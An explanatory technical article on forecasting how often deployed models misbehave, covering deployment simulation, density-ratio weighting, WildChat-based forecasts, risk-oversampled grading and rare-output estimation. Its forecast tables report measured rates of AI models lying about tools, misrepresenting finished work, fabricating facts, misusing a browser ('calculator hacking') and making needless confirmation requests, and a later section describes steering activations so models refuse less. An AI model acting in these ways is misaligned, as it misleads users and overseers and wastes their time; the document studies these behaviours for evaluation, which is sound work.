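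The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They exclude conversations from business and programming products and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mostly concern ordinary chat.

### Forecasts against outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a strong correlation between predicted and actual rates on a log scale (r = 0.91) across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was 1.5-fold, meaning that the larger of the two rates was 1.5 times the smaller. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

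The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

| Category | Forecast | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
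| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The forecast was almost exactly right about the threefold rise in lying about tools. For calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser described earlier, it predicted a fall, but the rate tripled, leaving the forecast 21-fold too low. Chance doesn't explain this error. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, its estimate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. That count is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000, but not with the observed rate of 35.

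Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less computation than running the simulation. The simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It won in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the other nine. The score is a log-likelihood, which gives more influence to common misbehaviours, and a few categories decided the result. A perfect forecast for calculator hacking alone would have put the simulation slightly ahead of the baseline, based on the published figures.

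So the simulation is most useful when a model's behaviour changes, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast. OpenAI has continued to use this kind of evidence. The GPT-5.5 system card estimates rates of disallowed content on traffic resembling production, and *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

### Separating the two sources of error

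A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on its own prefixes, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

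The first factor on the right is the error from the prefixes, since the model and the simulated environment are the same in both runs. The second is the error from the environment, since the model and the source of the prefixes are the same.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem because their results depend on files, websites and services that change.

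Density ratios could have helped only to a limited extent. Exact weights would make the old prefixes represent the new ones and so remove the prefix error on average, but that error was never larger than a factor of about 2.5. Removing it could even make a forecast worse, because the prefix error and the environment error sometimes offset each other. If old prefixes make a rate 1.5 times too high and the environment makes it 1.5 times too low, the unweighted forecast is right and the perfectly weighted one is too low.

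Nobody could have fitted those weights before release, because there were no conversations with GPT-5.4 to use as the target sample. The closest substitute is to use only the latest traffic. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. The researchers conclude that recent prefixes would probably have been better than the long window they used, although changes to the system prompt during each deployment complicate the comparison.

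### Why weights can't repair the environment

Let f_sim(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves after prefix x in the simulation, and f_real(x) the chance that it does so in production. Weighting the simulated results gives, at best, E_Q[f_sim]. The developer wants E_Q[f_real]. The difference is

E_Q[f_sim − f_real]

and it contains no weights. The covariate shift assumption fails here even though the text is identical in both settings. GPT-5.4's run on its own prefixes shows this directly: source and target prefixes come from the same distribution, every correct weight is 1, and the rate of calculator hacking is still at least eightfold too low.

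Incorrect weights can still give the right total. Suppose that calculator hacking occurs only in arithmetic questions, which make up 2% of prefixes, and that the model does it in 1.76% of them in production but only 0.2% in the simulation. The overall rate is then 35.2 per 100,000 prefixes in production and 4 in the simulation. Multiplying the weight of arithmetic questions by 8.8 would make the two rates equal, but the weighted sample would then represent users who ask about arithmetic 17.6% of the time, so every other forecast from it would be for the wrong population.

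The remedy is a better simulation. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding sessions at OpenAI with the simulated tools described earlier, its misalignment rates were just about within the error bars of the rates from the real sessions.

### Public chats from 2023 and 2024

Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new last reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

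The WildChat forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. They also identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% by guessing. This information is useful but coarse, and it came from unweighted conversations with much older models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), an OpenAI blog post from June 2026, adds o3 and GPT-5 to the three models above, uses a slightly different list of categories, and gives different averages. The rows on reasoning compare graders that could read the model's private reasoning with graders that, like most outsiders, could not.

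| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error on misalignment, reasoning visible | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Mean error on misalignment, reasoning hidden | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

In the blog post, Sheahan and Carroll also report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, than for the rest. This figure is hard to reconcile with their others. An error measured as the larger rate divided by the smaller is at least 1, so errors 37 times larger would be at least 37-fold. Yet the average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was 3.6-fold, and 95% of all predictions were within about 11-fold. The figure of 37 probably uses a different measure, perhaps one that a few very rare behaviours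 can dominate.

The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because the six categories also did significantly worse on a likelihood score. Poor coverage may be one cause, since WildChat contains little that resembles agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. These categories also depend most on tools, so some of the error may come from the simulated environment, which better prefixes would not fix.

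### Large shifts that matter little and small ones that matter greatly

WildChat differs from current traffic in users, topics, conversation length and the models that wrote the earlier replies. Nobody has published a density ratio for this shift, but a classifier would probably separate the two samples very well. The weights would then be extreme, and a sample of 100,000 conversations could have a tiny effective sample size. Still, the unweighted forecasts were off by a factor of only 2.44 on average, so for many ordinary failures, correcting for the whole shift could easily do more harm than ignoring it.

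Small changes in a harmful request's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards, and then estimated how likely several open models were to comply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous paraphrase, which differed by a few words and meant nearly the same thing.

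Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the contrast, but harmful answers did turn up sooner when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the paraphrases with the highest estimates.

The two findings are compatible because deployment simulation averages over hundreds of thousands of prefixes, so the mix of dangerous and harmless wordings stays similar from one period to the next. A benchmark with a single wording per request lacks this averaging, and a deployed product could lose it too, for example by rewriting every user's request in the same style before passing it to the model. An embedding might miss the difference in wording, as with the altered maths problems, and the fitted weights would then stay close to 1 while the failure rate changed a hundredfold.

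Averaging over replies can also hide requests that sometimes get harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. Its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of them, but for 74%, at least one of 10,000 random replies was harmful. One random reply per prefix is enough to estimate an average rate, but it can't show that any particular request is safe.

### Weighting a benchmark by its mix of topics

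Weighting is more likely to work when the relevant shift is in a few categories whose shares the evaluator can count. If a topic makes up 30% of 100,000 deployed conversations, the standard error of its share is about 0.14 percentage points, so the evaluator can estimate its weight precisely as long as the benchmark also contains many conversations on that topic. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* builds on weights of this kind and adds a way to reduce human grading.

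The method needs cheap measurements for every benchmark item, such as scores from a judge model, and true grades for a random subset. With every average weighted by the deployed share of each item's profile (its topic, for example), the estimate is

Ȳ_graded − β · (S̄_graded − S̄_all)

where Ȳ_graded is the average true grade, and S̄_graded and S̄_all are the average cheap scores in the graded subset and in the whole benchmark. Suppose the weighted failure rate in the graded subset is 4.4%, the judge flags 6% of that subset and 7% of the whole benchmark, and β is 0.8. The graded items seem to have been slightly too easy, and the estimate rises to 5.2%. A judge that is too harsh everywhere does no damage, because its bias cancels in the subtraction. The choice of β affects mainly the precision.

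If the evaluator grades a fraction π of the benchmark and the cheap scores explain a share R² of the variation in the weighted grades, the variance falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

With π = 0.1 and R² = 0.5, this is about 1.8, equivalent to grading 1.8 times as many items. In tests on eight benchmarks, a related estimator had a mean squared error 5.5 times lower than using true grades alone. But those tests measured accuracy within groups of questions, such as those of similar difficulty or length. The version with deployment weights has been proved but not tested, and the proof assumes that the weights are known and bounded. Proxy scores reduce the number of true grades needed, but the evaluator can't use them to discover that the profile is missing, say, tool access.

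### Oversampling risky conversations on purpose

An evaluator can also create a difference between source and target deliberately, by grading more of the conversations that look dangerous and recording how likely each was to be chosen. Williams and colleagues suggest this for failures that a uniform sample would probably miss. For example, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

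Suppose a developer has a million deployed conversations and can grade only 10,000. A keyword filter flags 2% of the million as risky, and the developer grades equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | 2% | 98% |
| Share of the graded sample | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| True failure rate | 1.5% | 0.005% |
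| Expected failures among 5,000 | 75 | 0.25 |

The weighted estimate is (75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 1.96)/10,000 on average, or about 35 per 100,000, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 10 per 100,000, compared with 19 for a uniform sample of the same size, which would contain only three or four failures. A uniform sample would need about 32,000 grades to match the weighted estimate's precision. But the usual formula gives an effective sample size of only 5,200, because it does not account for where the failures are.

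Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. In 78% of samples, the graders find no failures among them, and the estimate is close to 30 per 100,000. But finding no failures in 5,000 unflagged conversations is compatible with up to 59 further cases per 100,000 overall. If the filter caught every failure, the standard error would be about 3, but the developer couldn't tell from the flagged conversations whether it did.

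The weights in this example need no classifier, calibration or overlap test, because they follow from the sampling plan. A bad filter makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that every conversation had some chance of selection. But an error in an inferred weight does bias the estimate. Suppose an outside evaluator received the same 10,000 grades without the sampling plan, and a fitted classifier gave flagged conversations a weight of 0.08 instead of 0.04. The estimate would rise from 35 to about 65 per 100,000. With equal sample sizes, the classifier would make this error by predicting a probability of 7.4% instead of 3.8%, a difference few calibration checks would catch.

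OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation also oversamples risky cases, since it consists of production prompts that previously led to misbehaviour. But the sampling probabilities are missing, so no known weight would turn its scores into deployed rates. Williams and colleagues instead fitted a curve relating past scores to past rates. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, the evaluation predicted the direction correctly in seven of 13 cases, compared with 12 of 13 for the uniform sample. For extremism, it recorded no failures in any of four models, while the real rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

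### Exact weights for very rare failures

Evaluators can go further and construct the risky texts themselves, as Wu and Hilton (2024) did for inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They defined artificial distributions in which each token is independent, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, and estimated how often a small model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, so plain sampling would usually find no cases where the model chose that token.

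One of their methods makes an input token more common if it tends to raise the score of the wanted output. If p_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i and s_i(x) is its estimated effect on that score, the method samples from

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) · exp(s_i(x)/T)

where T controls how strongly the sampling favours such tokens. The weight of an input is the product of the known ratios p_i/q_i. A second method lets the tokens depend on each other, and it did better on the larger models. Both beat plain sampling and two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations.

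The largest of these models had four layers, and real prompts don't consist of independent tokens. The search can also fail completely. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model computes a cryptographic hash, and no feasible search finds an input that produces a chosen output, even though the probability of that output is easy to calculate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's activations instead of text, partly because text is discrete and hard to change gradually.

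Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and oversample dangerous replies. They alter the model's activations so that it refuses less often, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities are exact, as in reward modelling.

Exact weights can still vary widely over a long reply, so the method includes two safeguards. The first mixes a share α of the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's, so that no token ratio exceeds 1/α. The second switches back to the original model after the first few tokens, so all later ratios are 1. With α = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, for instance, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, however long the reply.

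On the harmful requests, 1,000 weighted replies generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across the benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary replies contained no failure, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates. The method also needs an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original, or the estimate will usually be too low.

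In both studies the evaluator knows the weights because the evaluator chose the target, which is an artificial distribution in one and the replies to a fixed prompt in the other. When the target is the conversations of deployed users, the ratio is unknown again. Angell and colleagues predicted the highest risk among unseen requests with some success, but they had split one set of paraphrases at random, so the "deployed" requests came from the same distribution as the tested ones, and many were rewordings of the same originals. With a real shift, the full weight would be the product of the designed ratio and the ratio between the new and old prompt distributions, and the evaluator would know only the first.
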